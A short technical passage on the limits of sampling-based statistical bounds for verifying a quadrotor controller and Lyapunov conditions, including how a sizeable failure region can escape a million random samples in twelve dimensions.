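Statistical bounds don't depend on the state dimension. If all n independent random starts succeed, the earlier formula gives a failure probability of at most 0.03% for n = 10,000 and 0.0003% for n = 1,000,000, with 95% confidence. For the 12-dimensional quadrotor, the 0.0003% bound would apply to starts drawn in the same way as the million simulated ones, provided those were independent. For the policies that Long and colleagues sampled, the formula bounds the share of states that violate the Lyapunov condition, not the share of trajectories that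 fail. Because a trajectory passes through many states, a small set of violating states could lie on the path of many trajectories.

In high dimensions, a controller with a low failure probability can also have a sizeable region of starting states from which it fails. If that region spans 30% of the width of a 12-dimensional box in every dimension, a million starts drawn uniformly from the box would all miss it 59% of the time.
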